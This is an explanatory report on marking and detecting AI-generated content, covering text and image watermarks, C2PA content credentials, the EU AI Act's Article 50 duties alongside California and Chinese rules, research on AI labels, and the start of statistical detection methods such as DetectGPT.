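Detection probably fell so far, even with three quarters of the original words intact, because the numbers at each position depend on the preceding tokens as well as the key. If the software uses the last three tokens, the detector can recover the right numbers for a token only when that token and the three before it are all unchanged. About 66% of positions meet this condition when 10% of tokens are replaced at random, but only 32% do when 25% are replaced. Applying those losses to a detector that starts at 92%, again assuming a normal curve, gives detection rates of about 55% and 13%, not far below OpenAI's results.

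Using fewer preceding tokens would make the watermark more robust. But the same sequences would recur more often, which reduces variety and leaves the detector with fewer independent tests.

Sander and colleagues found the same general pattern as OpenAI. Random word substitutions reduced detection of textGrain and TextSeal2 at a similar rate, and almost no mark survived when a language model paraphrased the whole text. Anthropic expects its mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. Some experimental methods mark the meaning of whole sentences instead of individual tokens. According to Phan and colleagues, these methods tolerate changes of wording better but require extra computation and sometimes several attempts at each sentence.

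The figures are still useful for text that people copy and paste with little change, which probably includes a lot of spam and low-effort deception. They are much less encouraging for text that a student has revised thoroughly or a propagandist has had time to rework. OpenAI warns that good results under ideal conditions don't guarantee reliable detection in everyday use. OpenAI and Anthropic currently let only approved organisations use their detectors.

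### Does marking harm the writing?

The technology writer John Gruber strongly objected to Anthropic's announcement. *AI text watermarking and quality loss* (Keyvan, 2026) quotes him as writing that "It’s unacceptable for a tool to sacrifice an iota of clarity" and other qualities to hide clues about a text's origin. In a later article, Gruber hoped that marking did no harm but thought this highly unlikely.

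Goedecke argued on a personal blog that a watermark does not make a model choose worse words than it otherwise would, and that people who worry about this misunderstand the method. If Claude would choose "overcast" 80% of the time and "grey" 20% in some context, it will still write "grey" 20% of the time on average with the watermark, though the same key may push one sentence towards "grey" and others towards "overcast". The watermark also can't make Claude use an obscure synonym that it would never have used otherwise.

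The best evidence on whether watermarking affects text quality comes from Google. According to Anthropic's summary of the *Nature* paper, Google DeepMind served a watermarked model to some live Gemini traffic and found no statistically significant difference from the unmarked model in how often users gave answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a separate controlled study, people compared marked and unmarked answers side by side and saw no difference in quality. Anthropic reports that it found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text in internal tests. Sander and colleagues found that TextSeal2 did not change accuracy on competition mathematics.

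The live test is persuasive because real users made their own requests and had no reason to look for a watermark. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a crude measure, and a writer as particular as Gruber might notice something that most users don't. But there is no reason to expect a distortion-free method to make answers worse on average, and neither study found that it did. The complaint is therefore weak for a single answer. It would be stronger against a green list with a large bonus, which pushes the model towards words to which it assigned a lower probability.

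Keyvan's better objection concerns several answers rather than one. According to the supplement to Google's paper, marked answers to the same prompt are more similar to each other than unmarked answers are, which could lower the quality of a system that generates many answers and selects the best. Keyvan points out that ordinary users do something similar when they dislike a suggestion and press retry. Some people also ask a model the same question several times and trust an answer more if it keeps coming back, but that agreement is weaker evidence if the watermark makes the answers less independent.

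Keyvan cites a small test by Natzir Turrado, a technical consultant who ran SynthID-Text on an open model and gave it the same prompt, about a memorable seaside holiday, five times. Four of the marked answers had almost identical openings, while the unmarked answers had three different openings. Five answers from one prompt can't show how large the effect is in Gemini or Claude, but the result agrees with Google's description. Keyvan found no sign in the paper that Google had asked people to judge the variety of several answers. A fairly simple study could, for instance, give some writers ten marked suggestions and others ten unmarked ones, then ask how many they could use.

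Providers can reduce the problem by giving the key less influence, as textGrain's budget does, but this makes the marked text somewhat harder to detect. How much variety to give up depends on the use. A company that answers refund requests may want similar answers anyway, while a novelist asking for twenty possible endings wants them to differ.

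## Marking images and recording where they came from

A content credential can show which program made an image, when, and what edits followed. A watermark holds much less information but stays in the pixels when the file around them changes. OpenAI began attaching credentials to its images in 2024. In May 2026 it added SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, because screenshots, uploads and format changes can destroy a credential (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026).

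### Making and checking a credential

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is the industry group that writes the standard for credentials. Its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, gives the example of a camera that supports the standard. When someone takes a photograph, the camera does the following.

1. It writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions. One compulsory assertion shows whether the file is new or whether someone opened an existing file for editing. Another field can show whether a camera captured the picture or a model generated it.
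2. It calculates a hash from the image data. A hash is a short code that comes out differently if even one pixel changes.
3. It signs the assertions and the hash with a secret key. A certificate from a trusted issuer links the key to the camera's maker.
4. It stores the signed record in the image file.

An AI image service does the same on its own servers. To check the record, software verifies the signature, confirms that the certificate's issuer is on a list of trusted issuers, and recalculates the hash. The signature fails if someone has changed the record, and the hashes don't match if someone has changed the pixels.

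Editing an image changes its pixels, so an editor that supports C2PA adds a new record with its own hash and signature and keeps the old one as history. C2PA recommends doing this only at significant moments, such as when the user exports the file. The new record can also mark which part of the image AI altered, as C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) describes.

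Software that doesn't support the standard may drop the record when it re-saves the file. It may also keep the old record after compression has changed the pixels, and a checker will then report that the image changed after signing. A screenshot always loses the original record because the device creates a new file from what is on the screen.

Intact records of where an image came from are still rare. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news, checks images from websites for them. In July 2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* listed 15 records in 6,845 images, or 0.22%, and four of the 15 were on IPTC's own site. One record no longer matched its picture, and another had an expired certificate. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, and no camera maker had signed any.

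### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature doesn't prove that the signed statements are true. Adam Horshack showed this by getting a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that months later one of Adobe's checking tools still accepted the signature, while another company's tool rejected it. Neither tool mentioned the revocation.

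Golaszewski and colleagues also found that someone can replace the timestamp on a record without being detected. According to the specification, records with trusted timestamps can remain checkable indefinitely, but an image from a pilot project in Arizona passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The January 2026 version of the standard includes some of their suggestions, but the April version addressed none of their remaining concerns.

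Researchers at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, are more optimistic about part of the system. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) think a credential can give high confidence when a company both generates and signs a picture on well-protected servers. A camera or personal computer is harder to secure because its owner controls it, though phones and cameras with protected chips are more secure. For now, then, a credential is better evidence that a picture came from a large AI service than that a camera recorded a real scene.

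### Training a watermark to survive editing

SynthID marks text by influencing the choice of tokens, but it marks an image after the image has been generated. This lets Google use one detector for many generators. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way.

The system has two neural networks. An encoder makes tiny changes to the pixels, and a decoder judges whether a picture contains them. During training, the encoder marks a picture, and software then randomly crops, rotates, compresses or otherwise edits both the marked and unmarked copies. The decoder has to identify the marked one, and training adjusts both networks to reduce its mistakes. The encoder therefore learns to make marks that survive these edits. For example, it learns not to put the whole signal in one corner, because the decoder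 would miss the mark whenever that corner was cropped away.

Gowal and colleagues write the training goal as

minimise E[ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

Here x is the original picture, f is the encoder, τ is a random edit and g is the decoder. The decoder should answer +1 for a marked picture and −1 for an unmarked one, and the penalty ℓ grows when it is wrong. E is the average over pictures and edits. The condition on the right keeps the visible difference d between the original and marked pictures below a limit ε. Raising this limit makes the mark easier for the decoder to detect but more visible.

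Google relies mainly on people to judge whether a watermark is visible, because automatic measures can miss small but obvious flaws. In the published comparison of eight watermarking models, raters looked for flaws in marked and unmarked pictures. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, added the fewest flaws.

The researchers then applied 30 kinds of everyday edit to 10,000 photographs. The table shows the share of marked pictures that SynthID-O and WAM each detected at a false positive rate of 0.1%. WAM, a method from Meta, was the best of the other methods on each of the edited sets shown.

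| Edits | SynthID-O | WAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| All 30 kinds, at random strengths | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All 30 kinds, at the strongest setting | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Spatial changes such as rotation, at the strongest setting | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Several edits combined, at the strongest setting | 98.06% | 55.96% |

These results are far better than those for edited text, but Google tested its own product and chose the range of edits, and the results don't cover deliberate attacks. Gowal and colleagues say perfect security is impossible, and Young and colleagues expect sophisticated attackers to be able to defeat both watermarks and credentials. A platform that checks millions of uploads would also need a false positive rate well below 0.1%.

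SynthID-O can also carry a 136-bit message, for instance to identify which model made the picture. Reading the message is harder than detecting the mark. After random edits, the decoder read 99.59% of individual bits correctly. If its errors were independent, it would read all 136 bits correctly in only about 57% of pictures. The true share is probably higher, since errors tend to cluster in badly damaged pictures. A provider can also repeat information within the message so that software can correct some errors.

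### Using the watermark to find a lost record

A provider can keep a copy of each credential in a database and put its reference number in the watermark. If a platform strips the credential, a checker can read the number and retrieve the copy. C2PA calls credentials that can be recovered this way "durable credentials".

Recovery works best when the pixels are unchanged, because the checker can then confirm that the stored hash matches the picture. A screenshot usually changes the pixels. The checker may still find the right record, but can't confirm that nobody has altered the picture since the provider signed it. Young and colleagues examined 60 possible combinations of results from credentials, watermarks and a database of similar images. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all of them depended on a matching hash.

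Young and colleagues suggest that public tools should show only high-confidence results and leave weaker ones to forensic investigators. They worry that someone could discredit a genuine photograph by making a trivial change to it with an AI tool. A checker that read only the watermark might then label the whole photograph as AI-generated, while a full credential could show the original and the small area that changed.

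OpenAI's public tool accepts either a watermark or a credential as evidence that OpenAI's tools generated an image, so it identifies many screenshots that a stricter tool would miss. This is reasonable if the tool makes clear which mark it found, because a watermark alone reveals little about how much of the picture AI produced. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* adds that a conflict between a watermark and a signed history is itself a reason for investigators to look more closely.

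### Tools, cameras and platforms

OpenAI's tool checks images from ChatGPT, its coding product Codex and its API, and since July 2026 it has also checked supported audio. Anthropic's free Claude Content Checker reads the credentials on PNG and JPEG files from Claude. These credentials show that Claude processed a file, but it may only have converted an existing picture at someone's request.

As with text, a checker currently has to query each company's watermark system in turn, according to IPTC (2026). In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found detectors for only six of the thirteen companies it examined and fooled all but one of those detectors.

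Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to support C2PA, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Google's Pixel 10 phone and some Canon and Nikon cameras now support it too.

Social media platforms have promised to label AI images but do so inconsistently. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a March 2026 audit in which a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms.

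| Platform | Share labelled as AI |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

In Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, the platforms correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts, or 33%. Both audits counted labels that users could see, not credentials that survived in the files. Some platforms read a credential for internal purposes without showing it to users.

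IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* traces much of the inconsistency in labelling to incompatible software. Meta's generator used an unsigned label that Instagram read but LinkedIn ignored. LinkedIn read C2PA records instead, so it labelled everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. Pinterest could read OpenAI's C2PA records but not Google's more complex ones. Companies could fix these faults without advances in watermarking. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July, though that doesn't show whether its labelling has improved.

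### One image from ChatGPT to a checking tool

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a photograph of a flooded railway station and posts it as news. In the table, we assume that SynthID works as well on OpenAI's images as it did in Google's tests.

| Step | Credential | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| The user downloads the image | Present and valid | Present |
| The user crops it in an editor that supports C2PA | The editor adds a new record and keeps OpenAI's as history | Very likely survives |
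| The user posts it on a social media platform | The platform may use it for a label but remove it from the public copy | Very likely survives |
| A reader takes a screenshot | Lost | Very likely survives |
| The reader uploads the screenshot to OpenAI's tool | The tool finds none | The tool probably detects it and identifies the image as OpenAI's |

The reader learns where the image came from, but not when the user made it or what they changed. The tool also doesn't check whether the station flooded. Anthropic's checker would find nothing, because it looks only for credentials from Claude.

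No tool would find a mark on either a picture from an open-weight model with its marking switched off or a genuine photograph from a phone without C2PA. Readers therefore can't use the absence of a mark to tell the two apart.

This will matter more as credentials become common, because people may start to distrust any picture without one. Young and colleagues worry that this distrust would make it easier to dismiss pictures of human rights abuses taken on devices that can't add a credential.

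### The risk to photographers and sources

A record of where a picture came from can also help someone find the person who took it. *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, a report by the human rights organisation WITNESS, describes a hypothetical documentary filmmaker whose editing software adds her account details to every file she exports. She entered her name when she installed the software and has never opened the advanced menu where she could turn this off. When she tries to send a clip anonymously to a press freedom group, the file contains her name. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes the scenario in full.

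C2PA doesn't require a creator's name, and it encourages software makers to let people choose what a record includes. People can also remove some assertions later, though the record will show the removal. These options would have helped the filmmaker only if she had known about them. The software would have protected her much better if it had left names out by default and shown her what a file would reveal before she exported it.

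Leaving out the signer's name may not be enough to protect their privacy, because two pictures signed with the same certificate clearly came from the same source. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) compares four ways to protect signers.

| Design | Can viewers link two pictures to one signer? | Can the certificate's issuer recognise the signer? | Does it work with C2PA now? |
|---|---|---|---|
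| A self-made certificate under a pseudonym | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
| A new certificate for every picture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Signatures that reveal only chosen facts, such as membership of a news agency | No | No | No |
| A mathematical proof that the certificate is valid, without showing it | No | No | Partly: current checkers can't read it |

Google's Pixel 10 uses a new certificate for every picture. This stops a viewer from linking one photographer's pictures to each other, but a government could still order the issuer to reveal who received a certificate. The last two designs would prevent that, and Paquin has built prototypes of both. Until checkers support them, a newsroom can examine a source's original privately and publish a copy under its own signature. Readers then have to trust the newsroom, as they do when it quotes an anonymous source.

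Some choices made to protect privacy have weakened security. C2PA made checks for revoked certificates optional because an online check can reveal which pictures someone is viewing, and this contributed to the Nikon problem. Golaszewski and colleagues would let checkers download a list of all revoked certificates, which protects viewers better, but C2PA forbids this. The Pixel 10 Pro leaves a photograph's location outside the signed data so that people can remove it later, which also lets someone insert a false location without breaking the signature.

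No signature design can protect photographers from a law that requires their names. WITNESS points out that a government could make journalists register before their pictures carry a valid credential, without any change to the C2PA standard. Laws that require marks on AI images don't have to identify users, since a mark can identify only the generator. But legislators would need to keep the requirement to mark images separate from any requirement to identify people, and the same applies to watermarks. A 136-bit watermark message has ample room for a user's identity, because 33 bits are enough to give everyone in the world a different number.

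## Meeting the legal duties to mark and label AI-generated content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides disclosure duties between providers and deployers. Providers must put a machine-readable mark in what their systems generate (Article 50(2)). Deployers must visibly label a much smaller range of content, namely deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest (Article 50(4)). Each duty has its own exemptions, so a publisher can often lawfully publish content that has a hidden mark but no label.

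### What a provider must mark

The marking duty covers synthetic text, images, audio and video. The European Commission's *Article 50* page says marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these terms. A reliable mark lets a detector identify content accurately in normal conditions, and a robust one survives common edits and deliberate attacks. Interoperable detection works across different companies' systems. Providers may take cost and the state of the art into account, so a text watermark that disappears when someone paraphrases the text can probably comply if nothing better is ready for use.

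A mark does not comply if nobody can check it. Under the guidelines, a provider should also offer a way to detect the mark, with results that an ordinary person can understand.

The duty doesn't cover some output, including single words, image captions, computer code with its comments, and messages read only by other machines. Article 50(2) also exempts standard editing and changes that don't substantially alter the user's input. The guidelines give examples of both exempt and non-exempt changes.

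| No mark required | Mark required |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and spelling | Rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Translating a text | Summarising a text |
| Removing red-eye, blurring faces | Adding or removing a person so that the picture's meaning changes |
| A custom voice that speaks a disabled person's own words | Realistic speech in a specific person's voice |

Translation is a surprising entry in the left-hand column, because the model generates every word of the result. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could rule differently.

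A company that retrains somebody else's generator and offers it under its own name becomes a provider too. It can rely on the original developer's watermark but is still responsible for making sure the watermark complies. Open-source systems have no general exemption from Article 50.

### What a deployer must label

Only professional users count as deployers. Someone who makes a deepfake and posts it for fun has no duty to label it, but someone who regularly earns money from deepfakes does. A platform that only hosts other people's content isn't a deployer either.

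The act defines a deepfake as generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Under the guidelines, "existing" also covers realistic but invented people. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The deployer must consider whether children or elderly people in the likely audience would be deceived. A generated video of a chief executive congratulating the staff qualifies, as does an advertisement that makes a product look better than it is. Videos of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower or of mice arguing about cheese don't qualify.

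People must be able to see or hear the label without a tool, so a deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark. The deployer must still disclose a deepfake in an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

The labelling duty for text is narrower and applies only to text published to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. Generated novels and ordinary marketing copy need no label. Public-interest text is also exempt if it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

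### Dates, fines and enforcement

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, gave providers of systems already on the market by then until 2 December to meet the marking and detection duties. Deployers got no extra time to start labelling. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, nobody has to label content from before August.

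Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with some allowance for smaller companies. National authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and AI features inside the largest platforms and search engines. OpenAI would answer to the AI Office for ChatGPT, while a start-up that builds a writing tool on OpenAI's model would answer to a national authority. There is almost no evidence yet of how strict either will be, because the transition has only just ended.

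### The Code of Practice

Six independent experts led the drafting of a voluntary code that turns the article's general terms into specific commitments. The Commission published the code on 10 June 2026, and the Commission and the AI Board of member states later judged it adequate. Information Age reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have agreed to it.

Signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) changes how a company proves that it complies with the law. Authorities concentrate on whether a signatory keeps its commitments. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties, but has to demonstrate compliance in some other way and can expect more requests for information. The code notes, however, that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

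Signatories use two layers of marking, signed metadata and an invisible watermark, for images, audio, video, and text whose file format can hold metadata. Plain text can't hold metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. For other content, a provider may use a single technique if it can prove that the technique works at least as well as the two combined. Keeping logs or digital fingerprints of output is optional and can't replace the marks.

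Signatories must watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. This threshold is a compromise. OpenAI's detector misses about a fifth of unedited passages of that length, and a higher threshold would have spared providers from marking text that they often can't recognise later. But many product reviews, social media posts and scam messages are shorter than 150 words, so the code leaves much deceptive text unmarked. Before the code was final, the European Commission paid for an expert study, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), which was finished in January.

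Signatories must let people check for AI-generated content for free, except that a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very heavy use of an expensive detection tool. Even then, it may never charge regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools or civil society groups. Signatories must delete uploaded content immediately after the check. They must also explain whether a result rests on metadata, a watermark or something else, and let the user download a signed copy of the result. The copy could be useful in a dispute because it identifies exactly which content the tool examined.

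*Interoperability.* *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem* (Hof, 2026) describes a scenario in which a hundred companies each run the same open model and mark its output with their own key. To check one post, a reader would have to use a hundred detectors. If each detector independently had a 1% false alarm rate, about 63% of human-written posts would set off at least one.

The code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to deal with this. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) lists the permitted solutions: a standard interface that sends each query to the right detector, a readable "signpost" in the content that names the detector to use, a shared detector run by a consortium, or something equally good. A signpost would avoid most of the extra false alarms because the reader would run only one test. But it would also reveal that the content is marked to anyone who wanted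 to remove the mark.

The code offers deployers three optional EU icons for labelling content: one for fully generated content, one for AI-modified content, and a basic one that leads to further details. A label must be visible without a click and stay on screen long enough to be noticed. Audio needs a spoken disclaimer.

### Three examples

An employee writes a 120-word email to a client and asks Claude to correct the grammar. The provider has no duty to mark the result, because this is standard editing and the text is below 200 tokens in any case. The employer doesn't have to label it either, because nobody is publishing it to inform the public.

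Anthropic applies its watermark to everything Claude writes, without first checking whether an exemption applies. Proofreading leaves little or no watermark to detect, so the headline of The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) overstates the problem. The mismatch between the watermark and the exemptions is more serious for translation. If an employee wrote an email in Polish and Claude translated it into English, the guidelines would still exempt it, but a long enough translation would have a detectable watermark. Anthropic accurately tells users that a mark means only that Claude may have processed the text, but a client could easily overlook this.

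If the employee instead asks for a longer, more persuasive version, the exemption no longer applies and the provider must mark the result, but the employer still doesn't have to label it.

Suppose a newspaper uses AI to generate an 800-word article about hospital waiting times. The AI provider must watermark the article. The newspaper is exempt from labelling it if an editor with the power to reject the piece checked its facts and sources, and someone holds legal responsibility for publication. An editor's check of the spelling alone does not qualify the newspaper for the exemption.

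The reasoning is that readers can hold a responsible editor to account for an error however the text was produced. This is sensible, but the rule is hard to enforce because the code requires the newspaper to identify who is responsible and document how it organises its reviews, but not to record each one. An authority could therefore find that the documented procedure is good but be unable to tell whether the editor spent an hour or ten seconds on the article.

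Suppose a campaign consultancy generates a realistic video in which a health minister announces hospital closures. The provider of the AI system must add signed metadata and a watermark. The consultancy must put a visible label on the video, even if it thinks everyone will realise that the announcement is fake. If the video is obvious satire, the consultancy can use a less intrusive disclosure. A defamatory video would still be unlawful with a label.

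If a private citizen makes the same video at home, the provider's duty is unchanged, but nobody has to label the video. The platform has no labelling duty under Article 50. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections, and prominent labels are one of the measures it suggests. This leaves a large gap, because someone who wants to mislead voters may be exempt as a private individual, use an open model with its marking switched off, or ignore the law.

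### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, is narrower than Article 50 and does not cover text. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved its start date to 2 August 2026. China's labelling measures have applied since 1 September 2025 and go further than the EU's rules in some respects, mainly because they bind platforms and ordinary users.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
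| Content | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes |
| Hidden mark | Signed metadata and a watermark under the code; a watermark alone for plain text | Provider, system version, date and a unique identifier | Metadata naming the provider and numbering the content; watermarks encouraged |
| Visible label | Deployers label deepfakes and some public-interest text | Providers must offer users the option | Providers label content that could mislead; people who post it must declare it |
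| Checking | Free detector, though access for plain text can be limited | Free public detector | Platforms check metadata and add labels |

California's duties to mark content and supply a detector apply only to providers with more than a million monthly users. A violation costs $5,000 a day, so a company that left one fault uncorrected for a year would owe about $1.8 million. Under AB 853, large platforms must start showing users any standard provenance data in January 2027 and must not knowingly remove it. From 2028, camera makers must offer a way to record such data. The EU has no equivalent rule in Article 50. Since platforms often remove credentials or fail to display them, California may make image marks more useful than the EU does, even though it requires less of publishers.

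In China, a platform that finds a generator's metadata in a file must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no such metadata but the user posting the file declares that the content is AI-generated, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is no metadata or declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected to be AI-generated. A user can ask a provider for a copy without a visible label, but the provider must keep a record for at least six months, and the user still has to declare the content when posting it.

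The private citizen's video of the minister would therefore need a declaration in China, while California's act would require only the hidden mark. China's approach covers the most content. It also lets a platform label someone's genuine work as suspected AI based on an unmarked detector, and the six-month records make it easier for the authorities to trace who requested which content.

### Who may use a text detector?

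OpenAI and Anthropic offer public tools that check images for their marks, but neither lets the public check text. In October 2026, OpenAI let researchers and expert organisations start applying for access to its text detector, and it decides each application case by case. Rijo reports that the detector shows only whether it found an OpenAI watermark, not the user or the prompt. Anthropic promised in August to offer a free detection API to anyone, but has so far given access only to approved organisations.

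In *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise their own output*, Byrne (2026) reported on 2 December, the day the transition period ended, that large technology companies were still struggling to let people check whether text was AI-generated. Scott Aaronson, formerly of OpenAI, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

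The code lets signatories restrict a detector for plain text to verified experts while it remains less reliable, provided they lift the restriction once better methods exist. But experts with a legitimate need, including journalists, fact-checkers and schools, are supposed to get access. If OpenAI, which decides case by case, turned many of them away, that would be hard to reconcile with the commitment.

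The restriction may also be open to a legal challenge. The guidelines interpret Article 50(2) as requiring means of detection for everyone who may be exposed to the content, with no clear exception for text, but the Commission has approved a code that permits narrower access. A court could rule either way on whether the phrase "technically feasible" allows this.

OpenAI says it limits access because its detector can miss watermarks and give false positives. A teacher who pastes in one essay and gets a positive result may treat it as proof. A public detector would also help people evade detection, since they could change a few words and recheck until the mark was gone. They could also forge a mark by adjusting a human text until the detector wrongly attributed it to Claude or ChatGPT. Verfassungsblog (2026) applies a similar argument to photos, video and audio, criticising the code for making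 public access the default where determined bad actors have most to gain.

Evasion is a weak reason for caution with text, because rewriting the text with another model usually removes the mark anyway. Forgery is a better reason because it could hurt an innocent person.

Investor Bill Gurley objected that a company becomes "judge, jury, and prosecutor" if only it can read the mark. He exaggerates, but the problem is real. If a university has access to a detector and a student doesn't, the student can't check the result or show that the tool also flags other people's writing. Restricted access also makes it harder for outsiders to measure error rates. When The Next Web examined Anthropic's plans in August, the company had published no figures for false positives or false negatives.

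*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze et al., 2023) describes a way to hide a digital signature in generated text. The model's software picks short blocks of words whose hashes encode the signature bit by bit. Anyone can check the signature with a public key, but only the provider has the secret key needed to create it, which protects against forgery. The passage has to be long enough to contain a whole signature, and edits can break it, so the method suits long, unaltered documents much better than student essays.

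Until something better is ready, a limited public detection service seems preferable to none. A provider could refuse to judge short passages, cap the number of checks per person and publish its error rates. It could also guarantee access to anyone facing an accusation based on its detector. Caps would slow forgery without leaving ordinary readers wholly dependent on experts.

### Do visible labels change what people believe?

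User tests in several member states helped shape the EU icons. The tests measured whether people noticed and understood the icons, and Freshfields reports that versions with a word such as "modified" did significantly better than versions without one. Experiments on whether labels affect what people believe have given mixed results.

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made people rate a headline as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false, and even when a human had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants tended to assume that AI had written the whole article without human help.

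If readers take "AI" to mean that nobody checked the facts, a label on a carefully checked article would mislead them. This gives some support to the exemption for edited news. That interpretation also gives publishers a commercial reason to claim the exemption when their checking has been superficial.

Labels had much less effect on arguments than on headlines. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages were labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or left unlabelled. They moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, though about 95% of the people who saw one believed it. This may be because readers can judge an argument for themselves but have to take a headline on trust.

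The study closest to the case of the minister's video is Clark and Lewandowsky's *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026). Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing, some after a warning that it was fake. The video still influenced many of those who were warned, including people who accepted that it was fake. A label on the minister's video would be accurate and might help some viewers, but the minister could still lose votes over an announcement that never happened.

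Labels can also affect how people see unlabeled content. Pennycook and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that putting fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines made the false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. The study didn't test AI labels, but the same effect could easily occur on platforms that label only a third of AI-generated posts.

### The case against the rules and the case for them

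Critics complain that the marks catch honest users and miss deliberate deceivers, which is largely true for text. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) compares the marks to a badge of shame. Brittney Ball's *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (2026) describes them as "Machine-Only Transparency", because a provider can comply fully even if someone who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark.

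Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, worried about a digital trail attached to private thoughts. Under the guidelines, providers should not process information about who created the content when they mark or detect it. This addresses part of his concern, but only if providers follow the guidelines.

Defenders of marking point to benefits that don't depend on catching people determined to deceive. Developer Donn Felker noted that marks can help companies avoid training new models on old models' output. Aadit Sheth of The Narrative Company argued that readers should be able to tell whether a text reflects a person's thinking. The Commission hopes people will adjust their trust to what they are looking at, and it names fraud and impersonation among the main dangers.

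These arguments are strongest for images, audio and video. Marks survive ordinary handling much better in these media than in text, anyone can use the detectors, and a realistic fake does most of its damage by looking like a record of a real event. For text, the main benefit so far is to companies and researchers who work with large collections and can tolerate errors in individual cases. The EU could have begun with images, audio and video, as California did, and added text once the public had a usable detector.

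## Detecting machine-written text that carries no mark

When a text has no watermark, or has lost it, the person checking it can usually examine only the words. Statistical tests use the probabilities that a language model assigns to those words, while classifiers learn from labelled examples of human and machine writing. A provider can also search its own past outputs, if it has kept them.

### Statistical tests

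The simplest test runs the text through a language model and records the probability of each token, given the tokens before it. The log-likelihood score is the average of the logarithms:

(1/n) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens),

where n is the number of tokens. In the refund example from the first section, "look up" scores ln 0.637 = −0.45 and "deny" scores ln 0.019 = −3.96. Decoders favour probable tokens, and people choose improbable ones more often, so machine text tends to score closer to zero.

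The score also depends on the subject. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The tester sees only the answer. Without the request, "capybara" so close to "astrophysicist" is very improbable, so a log-likelihood test would classify the answer as human writing.

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, dealt with this by comparing a text with slightly altered versions of itself, which share its subject.

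1. The software hides pairs of neighbouring words until it has hidden 15% of the text, and a second model fills the gaps. It repeats this to make, for example, 100 rewrites.
2. The scoring model calculates the log probability of the original and of each rewrite.
3. The software subtracts the rewrites' average from the original's figure, d = log p(x) − mean log p(rewrites), and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewrites' figures.

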